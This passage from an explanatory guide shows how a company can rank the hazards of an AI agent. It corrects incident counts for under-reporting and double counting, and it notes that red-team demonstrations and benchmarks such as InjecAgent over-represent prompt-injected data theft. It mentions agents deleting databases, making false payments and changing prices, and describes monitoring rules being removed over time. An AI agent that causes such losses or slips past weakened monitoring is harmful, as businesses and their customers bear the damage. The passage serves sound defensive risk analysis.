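The agent could also change prices in the online shop without anyone checking. Suppose the record contains no such case. Dividing zero by the chance of publicity would give an estimate of zero, so the analyst can use the 95% upper bound of about three recorded losses. If the chance of publicity is 0.05, the upper bound on all such losses, recorded or not, is 3/0.05, or 60. That is twice the estimate for deletion, so the hazard stays on the list, and the wholesaler can rank it by estimating how much a day of wrong prices would cost.

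#### What a count of demonstrations would do

Suppose researchers have also published 40 demonstrations of data theft, five of false payments and two of deletion. Ordering the hazards by number of demonstrations would put data theft first and deletion last, although deletion came first in the corrected count of real losses.

The imbalance is realistic, since most of the demonstrations that Wang and colleagues collected disclosed data. Test suites can be just as one-sided. Kumar and colleagues found that an attacker's instructions trigger all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark, so it can't test whether an agent deletes something by accident.

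Dividing the number of demonstrations by the chance that a demonstration is publicized wouldn't fix this, because the main bias comes from which attacks researchers choose to try.

### Avoiding double counts

When one campaign has many victims, Kumar and colleagues give it a single record, whereas a count of breach notices might include every company affected. Independent events are the better unit for estimating how often a hazard leads to a loss. The number of victims is worth recording separately because it shows how far one break-in can spread.

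Suppose eight of the 12 recorded data thefts in the example came from one break-in at a software vendor. If each theft had a 0.6 chance of becoming public, the other four imply a total of about seven. The break-in counts as one event and needs no such correction, because it would almost certainly have become public. If the eight victims' chances were independent, the probability that all eight losses would stay hidden is less than 0.1%. The estimate for data theft therefore falls from 20 to about eight, and theft ranks below false payments unless a false payment's chance of becoming public is higher than about 0.13.

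When one theft enables another, an analyst should link the entries and count the chain once in any total of attacks. After the Nx attack, for example, a stolen developer token led to copied files and destroyed databases at one company. Each of these three losses is evidence for a different hazard, but they aren't independent attacks. If the evidence for a link is weak, as it is between Drift and Telus Digital, the analyst should note that in the entry.

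The ranking should also reflect the losses that one hazard can lead to. If a thief could use the agent's cloud key both to read customer records and to delete the order database, an exposed key should rank at least as high as the worse of those two losses.

Duplicate reports can inflate incident counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can appear as a new one.

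Some entries instead cover many events at once. In the AI Incident Database, the same search found 12 entries for 2025 that represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries about widespread behaviour. Counting entries would miss most of these instances, but if they were added to a list of individual cases, they would far outnumber the rest.

The number of articles attached to an incident isn't a good measure of its importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database often submits many of the reports on one incident. Combining several catalogues is even harder. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analysing incidents as a group requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

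When a catalogue records a flaw and its later exploitation separately, only the exploitation belongs in a count of losses. In the Cline case, that means counting the unauthorised release but not Adnan Khan's disclosure of the flaw.

### When to revise the order

A company should revise its list of hazards before it gives an agent access to a new tool. If the wholesaler lets its agent issue refunds as well as pay suppliers, an analyst should derive the hazards again from the new permissions. The payment hazard might then include money sent to fake customers, and cases of supplier fraud provide little evidence about that risk.

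Access can also grow without a single obvious decision. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permission rules can accumulate one at a time, each with a good reason, while staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. A lack of alerts can therefore lead to weaker monitoring, which produces even fewer alerts. A regular review of open exceptions would catch some of these changes.

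Replacing the model is another reason to review the list, because the safeguards may fit the old model's behaviour better than the new one's. Wang and colleagues report that running their replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a company could afford to repeat those that resemble its own hazards. Even if an agent causes no harm in 15 sessions of one replication, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is still about 20%, and 30 sessions without harm lower the bound only to about 11%.

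A first realized loss should move a hazard up, especially if such losses seldom become public. In the worked example, a thirteenth data theft would add less than two to the estimate, but a second false payment would add 20. A mistaken report would add just as much, so the original source is worth checking before changing the order. A first loss at the company itself deserves more weight than one elsewhere, because it shows that the company's safeguards can fail.

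Changes in reporting duties affect the number of recorded losses even if the actual number stays the same. Suppose there are 20 false payments a year and a new law raises the chance of each becoming public from 0.05 to 0.5. The expected number of recorded cases rises from one to ten. An analyst who still divides by 0.05 would estimate 200 false payments and might wrongly conclude that they had increased tenfold. The analyst should use 0.5 only for losses that the law covers.

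Some new duties won't affect the list. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in 2027, would barely change the record for a wholesaler's agent because it applies to only a few AI developers and doesn't require public disclosure.

The chance that an incident is publicized can also change without a new law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably the much stronger effect. If so, a falling count of deletions could mean only that journalists no longer find them newsworthy. Before moving deletion down its list, the wholesaler should look for a reason to think deletions have become rarer, such as wider use of protected backups.
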